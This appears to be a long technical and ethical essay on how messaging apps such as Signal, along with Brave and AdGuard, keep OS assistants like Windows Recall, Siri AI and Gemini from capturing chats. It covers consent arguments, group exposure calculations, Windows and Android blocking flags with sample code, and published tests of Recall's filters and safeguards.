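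The point about the promise is weaker against Siri or Gemini, because Signal made the promise, not Apple or Google. The point about routine still applies, but more to some features than others. Recall takes its snapshots whether or not the user is thinking about the chat. When Ben asks Siri what Ana said about Friday, his act is closer to pasting, though he may not realise that the assistant can read the rest of the screen. Blocking automatic capture is therefore easier to defend than blocking a request the user knowingly made.

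Whether capture adds a recipient depends on where the data goes. Knodel and colleagues count a user's device as part of the endpoint, so they consider a model that runs entirely on the device fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. In April, Library Freedom Project's *We All Use Signal But Is It Safe?* (2026) addressed viral posts claiming that Siri could read Signal messages. It said that the data stayed on the iPhone, and that anyone able to read it there would already have access to the chats.

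This correction was fair, but it came before Siri AI, which can send requests to servers. It also leaves out disappearing messages, which can survive in a stored snapshot. Keeping a captured copy on the device is less harmful than sending it to another party, but it is still harmful if the copy outlasts the original.

The premise about consent has good legal support. Knodel and colleagues explain that nobody can consent for another person without recognised authority to represent them, and that existing consent law has no good way to handle data that belongs to several people at once. They cite Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi, who argue that if the subject of the data is a group, the consent of individual members is meaningless. A group chat seems a clear example, since one member's question to an assistant can expose what everyone wrote.

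But requiring consent may be too demanding. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which examines an EU bill that the Commission has since withdrawn, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns about Carol without her consent. A rule requiring consent from everyone mentioned would prevent assistants from reading any ordinary message, and a strict version would stop Alice from writing about Carol at all.

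Some of the people mentioned cannot be asked what they want. *Who are you?* (2026) studies AI systems that use a person's messages to imitate them. To build one, the lead author went through a personal archive that included confidences from friends who have since died. The researchers removed other people's names, but note that this can limit what the system recalls.

Contextual integrity handles Carol's case better. Alice may tell Bob about her if friends normally share that sort of thing, and the test is then whether letting the provider read it fits those norms. The people in the chat cannot consent partly because current products don't ask them. An app could ask every member before an assistant reads a group chat. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until users opt in, and they list group consent among the problems designers have to work through.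 Until someone builds this, the practical choice is whether the default exposes the other members.

The remaining premise, that the developer can act for everyone, faces two objections. The first is that Ben owns the phone. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a user who is entitled to access something should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent, because the agent is only exercising the user's right. Applied to Ben, this would mean that his assistant may read Ana's message for him because he may read it himself.

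This argument is persuasive when the agent does only what Ben could do himself. But Ben received the message under certain conditions, and his right to read it doesn't automatically include a right to send it to a company's servers. Similarly, a doctor's ownership of a filing cabinet doesn't determine who may read the patients' files in it. Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions that address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means available. A default that Ben can change comes much closer to meeting that condition than a block he can't remove.

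The other objection is that nobody appointed Signal to represent Ana and Ben. Both installed an app that advertises privacy, which is some evidence of the default they would want, but only weak evidence where AI is concerned. Many people chose Signal before these assistants existed, or joined because their friends were there. Signal also benefits from being seen to resist Apple and Google.

Bernheim and Whinston show that an intermediary who is indifferent to risk can solve the coordination problem among principals, provided that the principals cannot deal with the agent directly. Signal cannot prevent Ben from doing so, because he can turn off the block and ask his assistant whatever he likes. Signal can set the default for everyone, which is a more modest role and needs less of a mandate.

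The best reason to use that role to block is that wrongly permitting capture does more harm than wrongly blocking. If Signal wrongly blocks an assistant, Ben loses some convenience until he changes a setting. But if it wrongly permits capture, Ana may never find out, and as Knodel and colleagues point out, nobody can undo a disclosure. She also can't rely on the platform's default, which may change. Apple Intelligence, for example, was off by default in iOS 18.1 and on in iOS 18.3.

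### Ten people in one chat

A simple calculation shows why individual settings protect a group so poorly. Suppose a chat has n members, and each has a capture feature turned on with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that no device captures the chat is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With n = 10 and p = 0.2, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the app blocks capture on everyone's device, and the block works on 95% of the devices that would otherwise have captured the chat, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for each device and about 10% for the group. All of these inputs are assumed, and real rates could be very different.

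Ana can do little on her own to lower the 89% probability. Signal says its Windows setting covers only the user's own computer. If Ana's device has the block and the other nine don't, the probability is still 87%. This is a good argument for turning the block on by default, because she gains far more from the other members' settings than from her own.

Letting members override the block reduces its benefit. If one member in ten turns it off, regardless of whether they have a capture feature on, the probability rises to 2.9% for each device and about 25% for the group. The true figures might be higher, since people who want an assistant to read their chats have more reason to turn the block off.

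Independence is also a strong assumption. If all ten members work for one company that sets up their computers identically, either all the devices capture or none do, and the probability without a block is 20%. An operating system update could also defeat the block on every device at once, leaving the group as exposed as it was without one, so a developer can infer little about the worst case from the 95% figure.

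The formula also applies to leaks by people. If each member had a 20% chance of showing the chat to a friend, the group would leak just as often. Large groups were never very private, and a capture block can remove only the risk that comes from software.

### Four hard cases

**A blind user wants an assistant to read her messages aloud.** Her friends meant the messages for her, and she may not be able to read them without such a tool. Signal acknowledges that some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly on Windows while its block is on. It therefore made the setting easy to turn off, with a warning and a confirmation step to prevent people from doing so by accident.

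The override is necessary, but it gives her an unfair choice. A sighted user can read every message with the block on, while she may have to expose her contacts' messages to read them at all. If a local screen reader can read the messages aloud, nobody new receives them, and the app should make sure the screen reader works. If she prefers an AI assistant because it can also describe photos, her need still outweighs her contacts' interest in the default. The developer should check whether the platform offers a setting that allows reading aloud but not storage.

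**A partner turns capture on to spy.** Here the person changing the settings doesn't own the account. A controlling husband who knows his wife's passcode could turn on a feature that saves pictures of her screen, turn off Signal's block, and read the results later. As Library Freedom Project points out, he could already open her chats, but a stored history would save him from checking constantly and might preserve what she deleted. The block protects both the wife and everyone who writes to her.

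Signal's confirmation step guards against accidents but would not stop him. The app could require a separate PIN to turn off the block, and could show a notice while the block is off. Limiting how long the block stays off would also help. Levytam (2026), in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default*, reports that iPhone users can pause the protection for ten minutes. An override that expires is safer for the wife but a nuisance for the blind user, who needs her assistant all day. An app can offer her a permanent override if it also reads the notice aloud, so that a user who cannot see it still learns that someone has changed the setting.

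Capture is only one of his options. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "Signal"*, relays a report that Germany's Customs Office has used the ordinary feature for linking a desktop to connect a police-controlled computer to a suspect's messaging account, so that messages arrive there without anyone breaking the encryption. A husband with a few minutes alone with the phone might do the same. The developer should therefore treat linked devices as part of this case and make them easy to see and remove.

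If a bank must refund customers when criminals trick them or their AI agents into sending money, it has a stronger claim to restrict its customers than Signal does, because the bank bears the loss. It may reasonably refuse to let an agent confirm a payment, and hide security codes from screen capture, without letting customers override either restriction.

This reasoning does not cover the whole app. A customer who asks an assistant how much she spent on food last month creates a privacy risk mostly for herself, so she should be able to accept it. The bank could allow the assistant to read balances but not to move money, or provide a separate read-only connection. It might instead offer to remove every restriction if the customer accepts liability for losses. Her agreement might not reflect an informed choice, because few people read the terms they agree to, as Knodel and colleagues document.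 The bank would then shift its losses to customers who hadn't understood the offer.

A shop might block an agent that a customer has sent to find the cheapest kettle. The prices are public, and the customer wants the comparison. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's principal from its counterparty, the person on the other side of the deal, whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Here the customer is the principal and the shop is a counterparty. The shop wants to avoid comparison so that it can charge more, and that wish deserves much less weight than Ana's wish for confidentiality, because her trust made the conversation possible.

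Pattison and colleagues count price comparison, cancelling subscriptions and challenging unfair charges among the main benefits of agents. They also think the law on automated access, which US courts developed largely for bulk scraping, fits such agents badly. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, for example, depends partly on whether the user's permission is enough without the site's.

The shop can still have good reasons to restrict agents. Thousands of them could slow its website, and mistaken orders cost money. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a US court stopped an auction aggregator from crawling eBay's site, where its crawler made up about 1.5% of daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's complaint about mass emails to its staff because the emails had not damaged or impaired its servers. Neither load nor mistaken orders justify hiding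 the price from one customer's agent, since the shop can limit how often an agent visits and ask for confirmation at checkout.

### Telling protection from self-interest

Every developer in these cases would say that its block protects users. Four questions help to check this.

**Can the user override it?** A developer acting for users should usually let them turn a block off. Signal passes this test, though an override harms other members in the way the group calculation shows. The main exception is when the developer or someone other than the user would bear the loss, as with the bank's payment screen. Losses from competition don't count.

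**Is the block narrow?** A block should stop the harmful use and leave other uses alone. Signal does less well here because its block on iOS 27 also stops people from taking their own screenshots. Whittaker blames the platforms, since they give developers no easy way to refuse AI access without damaging the app. She asks them for a way to opt out of AI access alone, which suggests Signal would use a narrower tool if it had one. A developer that keeps a broad block after a narrow one becomes available would be harder to believe.

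A user whose AI assistant is blocked should have another way to do what she needs, such as a read-only connection, an export, or a local screen reader that works. The developer should also disclose what it blocks. Pattison and colleagues complain that platforms often block or degrade agents in secret, which leaves customers unable to tell a refusal from a broken page or to look for an alternative.

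**Does the developer exempt its own AI?** *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of who should control an agent's access to an account, includes the case of a platform that blocks the user's agent but still gains from automation through its own assistant or an official partner. If a shop says it blocks outside agents because they make mistakes, then launches a shopping agent that makes the same mistakes, its stated reason was probably not the real one.

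A developer that blocks outside AI assistants may have a legitimate reason to exempt its own. A bank's assistant, for example, may run on systems that already hold the customer's data, whereas an outside assistant would give another party access to it. The developer should then be able to name the conditions its own assistant meets and admit any other assistant that meets them. The same test applies to a platform owner that restricts third-party agents while its own assistant reads every app.

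## Keeping Windows Recall from capturing an app

Signal and the Brave web browser both prevent Recall, the Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen, from recording what their users read. Signal blocks every kind of screenshot of its window. Brave blocks only Recall, so its users can still take screenshots, but it relies on a setting that Microsoft designed for web browsers and that a messaging app may not be able to use.

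### Hiding a window from every capture

Each window in Windows has a property called display affinity, which controls where its contents may appear. An app sets it by calling a function with one of three values. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* defines them:

- WDA_NONE puts no restriction on the window.
- WDA_MONITOR shows the window's contents only on a monitor. In a screenshot, the window is blank.
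- WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE also shows the window only on a monitor, but leaves it out of screenshots altogether.

The Desktop Window Manager, the part of Windows that combines the open windows into one picture, enforces the setting. *The DRM Flag That Isn't DRM*, by the security firm IOActive, explains that when a program requests a copy of the picture, the manager builds one without the protected window's contents but still sends the full picture to the monitor.

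The `SetWindowDisplayAffinity` function dates from Windows 7, long before Recall. Microsoft announced its `WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE` option in *New ways to do screen capture* (2019), for programs that need to keep elements such as recording buttons out of a capture without leaving a black patch. To block Recall, Microsoft suggests that developers use another option, `WDA_MONITOR`.

IOActive considers the two values equally secure, but the older one leaves a black rectangle in the capture. The rectangle shows that something was hidden and how large it was, and a series of captures shows how long it stayed open. With the newer value, the capture shows the desktop behind the window, as if the app weren't running. A woman whose husband reads her Recall history would be safer with the newer value, because he wouldn't see black rectangles and question her about them.

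Signal calls the setting a digital rights management (DRM) flag, after the technology that protects films from copying. Taking a screenshot of a film on Windows can produce a similar black picture. On the function's reference page, Microsoft contrasts it with DRM and gives "no guarantee" that it will protect a window, but IOActive found a Microsoft guide to managing Recall that calls it a "DRM flag".

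IOActive sides with the reference page. Hardware DRM decrypts a film inside a trusted execution environment, so the readable picture never reaches the memory that Windows takes screenshots from. Display affinity leaves the readable picture in ordinary memory and only excludes it from screen captures. Hardware DRM is stronger, but it requires certified devices and a licence server, whereas display affinity takes one line of code per window.

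Signal Desktop has used display affinity by default on Windows 11 since May 2025, in a setting called "Screen security". Signal says Microsoft gave it no way to block Recall alone, so the setting also blocks screenshots that people take on purpose. Someone who wants to save a threatening message as evidence has to turn the setting off first. Screen sharing in Zoom, Teams and Meet also leaves the window out, so a user can't show a relative a confusing message during a video call.

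Signal warns that some screen readers and magnifiers may fail, but doesn't specify which ones. Display affinity blocks images of the window, so it is likely to do most harm to tools that work from images, such as a magnifier that enlarges a copy of the screen or an assistant that describes photos. A screen reader that uses the window's structured text description should have less trouble. But some screen readers also recognise text in images when an app lacks proper labels, and that function would find nothing. Before turning the block on by default, a developer should fix missing labels and then test each of these tools and functions separately.

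### Marking a window as private browsing

Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* says that Recall does not save private browsing in Edge, Firefox, Opera, Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers. A browser marks a window as private by calling the function SetInputScope with the value IS_PRIVATE, and it resets the scope to the default when the user leaves private mode. An input scope normally describes the kind of text a window expects, such as a web address or a file path. Microsoft also tells browsers in private mode to stop providing "user activities", the records that let someone reopen a page from a snapshot.

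Brave began blocking Recall in all its windows with version 1.81, which it announced in July 2025. Sahib writes in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* that the browser tells Windows that all tabs are private, so Recall never captures any of them. Ordinary screenshots still work. Sahib is particularly concerned about people with abusive partners.

Microsoft's condition is that the app has registered to handle http or https addresses, which lets Windows offer it as a program for opening web links. Every browser registers anyway, but a messaging app has no reason to. Sahib concludes that Windows gives other apps no way to disable only Recall.

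Microsoft requires the registration but does not explicitly require the app to be a browser. A messenger could perhaps register and pass any link it received to the user's real browser. But Windows might then offer the messenger as a browser to people who don't want one, and the block would work only if Microsoft tolerated the trick. A developer who tried this would also need to test whether Recall leaves the window out.

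| | Display affinity | Private input scope |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any app, for its own windows | Apps registered to open web links |
| What it blocks | Captures through Windows' ordinary capture functions, including Recall's | Recall's snapshots |
| What still works | Reading and using the app on a monitor | Normal use, and captures by other programs |
| Screenshots | The window is black or missing | No cost |
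| Screen sharing | Viewers see a black window or none | No cost expected, since the block affects only Recall |
| Accessibility tools | Some screen readers and magnifiers may fail | No cost, according to Brave |
| How the user reverses it | In Signal, turn off Screen security under Privacy and confirm a warning | In Brave, turn off Block Microsoft Recall under Privacy and security |

Microsoft could remove most of the drawbacks in the first column by letting any app use the second method. Signal and Brave have both asked for something like this. The change would be small because Recall already recognises the marking. Signal would then have little reason to block its users' own screenshots.

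### AdGuard's block

AdGuard, a program that blocks ads and tracking, added a "Disable Windows Recall" setting in version 7.21 for Windows. The setting stops Recall on the whole computer, whereas Signal and Brave protect only their own windows. Other apps' developers don't have to do anything for it to work, but the user can't use Recall at all.

Reports differ on whether AdGuard's Recall block is on by default. Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default* says it is. But AdGuard tells users to enable Tracking Protection in Settings, which turns on the Recall block automatically, and Windows Report's *AdGuard now joins in to block Windows Recall* describes it the same way. So installing AdGuard is not enough if Tracking Protection is off. A user who has Tracking Protection on but wants Recall back can uncheck the setting, as Holguin notes in *AdGuard joins Signal &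 Brave in blocking Microsoft Recall*.

### What Microsoft protects, and what it leaves to the user

Each person with an account on a shared PC has to opt in to Recall separately. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, they must also set up face or fingerprint recognition in Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, and confirm their identity whenever they open Recall. Windows encrypts the snapshots with keys that a security chip protects, and uses those keys only inside an enclave, an isolated area of memory. Users can delete snapshots, limit how long Recall keeps them, or remove the feature. Microsoft says a company's administrators cannot view an employee's snapshots on a work computer.

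Users can also choose apps and websites for Recall to leave out. The app filter lists only apps already on the computer. The website filter works in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome, and an entry for a bank's address also covers the bank's account pages. In other Chromium browsers, such as Brave, Recall excludes only private browsing unless the browser's developers add support for the website filter. A Brave user who turned off the browser's block on Recall would therefore have no dependable way to exclude only her bank's website.

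These filters are useful to Ben, who knows which apps he considers private, but Ana cannot set them on his computer. In *Microsoft's Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks*, AdGuard complained in 2025 that Recall did not exclude Signal or video calling apps by default. Signal's own block is on by default, including for Ben if he reads Ana's messages on Windows 11.

The remaining protection, also on by default, is a filter for sensitive information. A classifier on the PC checks snapshots for passwords, national ID numbers, credit card numbers and similar data. Microsoft says Recall does not save a snapshot if the classifier detects any.

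### Tests of the sensitive-information filter

In December 2024, the journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter by typing made-up personal data into several programs on a preview version of Windows and checking what Recall had saved. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reports that the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops. It missed a card number in Notepad beside the words "Capital One Visa", a Social Security number in a PDF loan application, and a web page Piltch had made with instructions to enter a credit card number. He got the same results when he repeated the test with one of his real credit cards.

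In August 2025, he tested more kinds of data on a Lenovo laptop for The Register's *Tested* (2025). The filter did better this time, and caught most of the financial data and Social Security numbers. In several cases, he changed the words or windows around the same kind of data to see what the filter depended on:

| Data | Version the filter caught, at least in part | Version Recall saved |
|---|---|---|
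| Credit card form on his own web page | With text such as "checkout page" and "Enter payment info" | Without that text |
| Text file of usernames and passwords | With the words "username" and "password" | Without those words |
| Social Security number in Word | After "My SS#:", when Recall saved only the first three digits | After "Soc:" |
| Passport photo | Fully visible | Partly covered by another window |

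These pairs suggest that the classifier relies heavily on labels. The three saved digits may come from a snapshot taken before he had finished typing, which would be a separate problem, because a filter can't recognise an incomplete number. Recall also saved his bank balance and a list of deposits, but left out the page with his account number.

Piltch used one laptop and a handful of examples, and he did not count repeated attempts, so his results show that the filter misses things but not how often. The two tests also used different pages, so it is hard to tell how much Microsoft improved the filter between them. Neither test included a chat. The filter looks for things like card numbers, and Ana's message about being treated for depression contains nothing like that, so a messaging app would need its own block even if the filter caught every password.

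The sign-in protection is also weaker than Microsoft's description suggests. Windows Hello requires a face or fingerprint during setup but afterwards accepts a PIN. Piltch used the remote access program TeamViewer to open his whole Recall history from a second computer, entering the PIN when prompted for his face.

In 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah demonstrated that once a user has signed in to Recall, other software running under the same account can collect the decrypted images and text without administrator rights. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he considered the encryption and the enclave sound. But Windows has to decrypt the snapshots to show them to the user, and the program that displays them runs outside the enclave. Hagenah also reported that he could extract some screenshots without signing in through Windows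 Hello.

Hagenah reported the problem on 6 March, and Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design. Malicious software on someone's account can already do a great deal of damage, so Microsoft has a point, but Recall lets such software collect what was on the screen weeks before it arrived, as well as watch what the user does from then on. An app that keeps its window out of the snapshots avoids this added risk, however well or poorly Microsoft protects them.

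### Recall in late 2026

Microsoft lists Recall's general release as 25 April 2025, but its support pages still call the feature a preview. GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026) put the share of Windows 11 PCs able to run it below 10% in April. When GeekWire asked about plans for wider availability, Microsoft pointed to two old blog posts.

Recall's future is uncertain. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name. In September 2026, Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* relayed a Windows Central report that Microsoft and PC makers were pulling back from the Copilot+ PC brand, under which they sell the computers that run Recall.

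In October, the site Windows Latest found an unannounced Microsoft app called Context Vault, also known as Project Pantheon. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that the app lets people search saved material with AI but does not take automatic screenshots, and that they have to install it from the Microsoft Store. Users choose what to save, such as a web page, a file or copied text. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, stresses that Microsoft has not confirmed any connection with Recall or any plan to release the app.

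If Microsoft releases it, Signal's block may keep chats out of the screenshots people save there, but it won't affect text that Ben copies from a chat. People choose to save messages this way, which makes a block harder to justify, but a saved message could end up in more places than a Recall snapshot. Huculak reports that the test version can use AI models in the cloud and could let outside tools such as Claude read what the user has saved.

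### How a block fails, and how to notice

Display affinity protects one window at a time. Dialogs, menus, tooltips and pop-up notices are often separate windows, and IOActive warns that each one starts unprotected. If an app protects only its main window, a snapshot can omit the chat but include a dialog that quotes from it. The function can also fail, for example if the app calls it on a window inside another window. If the code ignores the error value the function then returns, the developer may believe the window is protected. To check, the developer can open each kind of window in turn and select "Now" in Recall, which takes a snapshot immediately.

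The private input scope is easier to check, because Recall's icon in the system tray shows a filter badge when a private browsing window is open. If the badge is missing, the app may not have registered to open web links, or it may have set the scope on the wrong window.

An app's block does not cover content that appears in another program's window. For example, Windows displays Signal's notifications, and a user may open a photo from a chat in an image viewer or paste a message into a document. Recall's website filter has similar gaps. Microsoft says that parts of a filtered site can still appear in snapshots when another site embeds them, and that the site's name can appear in the list of tabs or the browser's history. To check for these gaps, a developer can put a different test phrase in each of these places and then search Recall for them.

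Remote access creates the same problem between two computers. Suppose Ben uses his laptop to control his office PC, where Signal is open. On the laptop, the chat is part of the remote access program's window. Microsoft says Recall leaves out supported remote desktop programs and saves the others unless they have their own capture protection. IOActive warns that protection may also fail on the office PC, because display affinity works only while the Desktop Window Manager is composing the picture, and it may not be doing so in a remote session or a basic virtual machine. Nothing on the screen indicates that the protection has stopped, so the developer has to check by taking test captures in both setups.

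Malicious software can turn the block off by getting inside the app's own process, where it can change the window's display affinity without any visible sign. Windows stops other programs from changing this setting, even if they have administrator rights. The app can detect a change by checking the setting regularly, and then hide the chat. It can't detect a capture made at a lower level of the system or a photograph of the screen.

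Microsoft can also change what either setting does. It describes display affinity as protection against "a specific set of public operating system features and APIs", so a later version of Recall could capture the screen some other way without breaking any promise to developers. Brave depends even more on Microsoft's goodwill because it marks every window as private, including ordinary browsing, and Microsoft could decide to ignore the marking from a browser that does this. The Register reported in August 2025 that Recall still respected Brave's marking.

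A developer would notice such a change when a planted phrase that Recall used to miss appeared in Recall's results after a Windows update, even though the app's code had not changed. By then, Recall might already have saved some users' chats, and updating the app would not delete them. Signal says it would stop supporting a platform that no longer let it keep its promises, which would leave its Windows users without a desktop app.

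## Keeping phone and Mac assistants from reading an app

Signal has restricted screenshots on Windows since May 2025. On 20 November 2026, it extended this approach to phones to keep Siri AI and Gemini from capturing chats. The iPhone app blocks screenshots from the start, the Android app starts blocking them when it detects an assistant, and the Mac app doesn't block them.

### What Signal did on each system

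On iOS 27, which introduced Siri AI, Signal blocks screenshots unless the user turns off a setting called "Block Siri AI". The block also covers the App Switcher, where iOS shows a thumbnail of each open app. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* traces the setting's name to a change in Signal's public code dated 2 November.

The setting is named for its purpose, but it blocks every screenshot, including the user's own. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) took a screenshot inside the app and got only the Signal logo on a white background. This was probably on an iPhone, since Android normally doesn't take the screenshot at all. The logo shows the user at once that the app has hidden something.

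Pogorelec's test is only indirect evidence about Siri, which may not capture the screen the way a manual screenshot does. To test the block properly, a developer has to open a chat that contains a planted phrase and ask Siri about it. The device and Siri must be set to the same supported language, or Siri AI won't run and the test won't work. As of 29 November, Apple's list of supported languages did not include Chinese.

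On Android, Signal now turns on its Screen security setting automatically when it detects an AI assistant's request to read the screen. Users previously had to turn it on themselves. The setting then blocks all screenshots in Signal on that phone until the user turns it off.

On Android, Signal waits for an assistant before blocking screenshots, rather than blocking them on every phone from the start as it did on the iPhone. This lets it explain the block when it begins. On many phones other than Google's Pixels, an app that has disabled screenshots can't reliably tell when the user tries to take one. If Signal blocked them from the start, users could press the buttons and get no picture, and Signal couldn't tell them why or which setting to change.

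The disadvantage is that the protection starts late, and only on phones where the detection works. Keverenge (2026), in *Signal now blocks Gemini and Siri AI from reading your messages*, notes that Signal cannot cover every Android device. A developer who copies this design should test an assistant's first request separately, because the block may come too late if the app learns of that request while Android is already collecting the content.

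When Screen security turns on automatically, a prompt lets the user turn it off again. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, the Android app's code then keeps the prompt from reappearing for 90 days. People would learn to dismiss the prompt without reading it if it appeared every time they used Gemini, but if it never came back, one hurried tap could expose their contacts' messages for years. Users who don't want to rely on the detection can turn Screen security on themselves.

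Some news reports did not clearly distinguish the two phone systems. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, wrote that Signal would stop users from taking screenshots by default on both companies' systems. Deccan Chronicle's *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026), a Reuters story, also described the restrictions as on by default. This is accurate for the iPhone, but on Android only the detection is on by default, so a user who never calls an assistant can still take screenshots.

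Signal says it found no function in macOS that reliably blocks screenshots. The system protects an app only against continuous screen recording, while most agents read apps by taking single screenshots. Signal therefore left the Mac app unprotected and advises people on macOS 27 to add Signal to Siri's list of excluded apps. That setting doesn't stop other companies' agents, and Google had started letting Gemini operate a Mac only the day before.

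The Mac gap also affects iPhone users who use Signal on a Mac. If Ben links Signal on his Mac to his phone, new messages arrive on both. The block on his iPhone does little to protect Ana if he reads most of her messages on the Mac.

### Android's two flags

An Android developer can set a flag called FLAG_SECURE on any of an app's windows. Android then leaves that window out of screenshots and screen recordings, and won't show it on an insecure external display. The flag is Android's counterpart to display affinity on Windows.

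An assistant can receive two things when it reads an Android screen, a screenshot and a structured description of the text and controls. Android collects them roughly as follows:

1. The user calls the assistant, or asks Gemini something that leads it to check the screen.
2. Android has each view in the app, such as a text field or a button, describe itself, and assembles the descriptions into a structure.
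3. Android takes a screenshot, in which any secure part of the screen is blank.
4. The assistant receives the structure and the screenshot. If a whole window has FLAG_SECURE, Android's public source code leaves the contents of that window out of the structure too.

Phone makers modify Android, so a developer should check the last step on several brands. Gemini has separate switches for "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot", so the developer can easily test each by turning it on alone and asking about a planted phrase.

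An assistant may mistake a blank area of a screenshot for an empty screen. Lee's *SurfaceView reports setSecure in AssistStructure* describes an Android change that partly addresses this problem for SurfaceView, a component that apps use for content such as video. If an app has marked the component as secure, the description of the screen that Android gives the assistant (the AssistStructure) now includes a label for this. The assistant can then work out which part of the screenshot will be blank, and could tell the user that the app has withheld something.

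FLAG_SECURE blocks screenshots of a window but does not stop an accessibility service from reading its text. Blind users' screen readers therefore still work, but a third-party agent with the same permission can read the text too.

To address this, Google added a second flag in Android 16, `accessibilityDataSensitive`, which developers set on individual views. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) explains that Android then blocks any app with accessibility permission from reading or pressing the view unless the app has declared itself an accessibility tool through the `isAccessibilityTool` setting. If an app makes this declaration falsely, Google Play rejects it and Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, blocks it on users' devices.

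Google designed the flag to protect against malicious apps that steal passwords or tap buttons in banking apps. An engineer at Revolut, a financial app, told Google that the company had built its own protection and could now gradually retire it. The flag should work equally well against an agent that a user has installed on purpose. Google recommends it for any view that displays personal or financial data, which would include a chat.

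This code protects a chat screen with both flags:

```kotlin
// In the activity that shows the chat
window.addFlags(WindowManager.LayoutParams.FLAG_SECURE)
setContentView(R.layout.chat)

// Android 16 (API level 36) and later
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= 36) {
    findViewById<View>(R.id.message_list)
        .setAccessibilityDataSensitive(View.ACCESSIBILITY_DATA_SENSITIVE_YES)
}

// A dialog has its own window and needs its own flag
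dialog.window?.addFlags(WindowManager.LayoutParams.FLAG_SECURE)
```

In Jetpack Compose, Google's newer toolkit for building screens, developers set `sensitiveData = true` in a view's semantics instead of using the second flag. An app that lets users override the screenshot block can remove the first flag with `clearFlags`.

The flags stop different readers:

| Reader | FLAG_SECURE | accessibilityDataSensitive |
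|---|---|---|
| The user's own screenshot or recording | Stops it | No effect |
| An assistant that uses a screenshot | Leaves the window blank | No effect |
| An assistant that uses the text structure | Should leave the window's contents out | Not designed for this |
| A third-party agent with accessibility permission | Blocks its screenshots but not the text | Stops it on Android 16, unless Google accepts it as an accessibility tool |
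| A screen reader declared as an accessibility tool | Can still read the text | Can still read the text |
| An agent with access to notifications | No effect | No effect |
| A program that can read the app's files | No effect | No effect |

An app needs both flags to keep out both Gemini and an agent like Muse. On older versions of Android, an agent with accessibility permission can still read the chat's text.

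A developer can test the second flag by writing a small accessibility service that omits the declaration and prints everything it can read. When the flag is on, the messages should disappear from the service's output, but TalkBack, Android's screen reader, should still read them aloud.

The second flag also affects apps whose developers don't know about it. Many developers use a setting called `filterTouchesWhenObscured` to prevent tapjacking, in which a malicious app covers the screen with a misleading picture so that the user presses a hidden button. Android now treats any view with that setting as sensitive. If a bank protected its "Pay" button this way years ago, some customers' agents may no longer be able to see it. A bank that wants to allow agents has to notice this and provide another way for them to pay.

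Google's judgement of what counts as an accessibility tool can determine whether disabled people can use an app through an AI agent. Suppose a woman with limited use of her hands relies on an agent to write and send her messages. If its maker has not declared it an accessibility tool, or Google rejects the declaration, she can't use it in any chat marked as sensitive. The messaging app's developer can't make an exception for her agent alone. The app can at most offer a setting that removes the flag, but this removes it for every other agent she has installed too.

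### What iOS gives developers

Apple gives apps less control over screenshots than Google does. iOS has long notified an app after the user takes a screenshot, which is too late to block it. It also notifies the app when someone is recording or mirroring the screen, so the app can cover its content until they stop, but this doesn't help against an assistant that takes a single screenshot.

Developers who want to block screenshots on an iPhone have usually relied on password fields, whose contents iOS leaves out of screenshots. A developer can place other content, such as a chat, inside the part of the field that iOS hides. Apple does not document this use, and an update could break it without warning. A developer who depends on it should take a test screenshot on every iOS beta, before users receive the update.

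Apple gives developers a setting called *denySiri*, which it defines as a value that "indicates whether to prevent access to Siri". It belongs to ManagedSettings, a framework for parental controls and similar restrictions. A parental control app could use it to block Siri on a child's phone, but the setting has no option for hiding just one app's screen, and a messaging app should not disable Siri for everything else.

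Apple's controls on other companies' agents are stricter. An ordinary iPhone app cannot read another app's screen or notifications, so most of the developer's difficulty comes from Apple's own assistant. This could change in the European Union if Apple had to give rival assistants the same access as Siri AI.

### How messages still get out

**Pop-up windows.** As on Microsoft Windows, a menu or dialog often has its own window, which does not inherit the main window's protection. CommonsWare's *PSA* lists Android components with this problem, including drop-down lists, the suggestions under a text field, the overflow menu and brief notices called toasts. Their contents appeared in screenshots and recordings, and reached Now on Tap, Google's assistant at the time, which read the screen. CommonsWare reported this in 2016, and Google replied that the components were working as intended.

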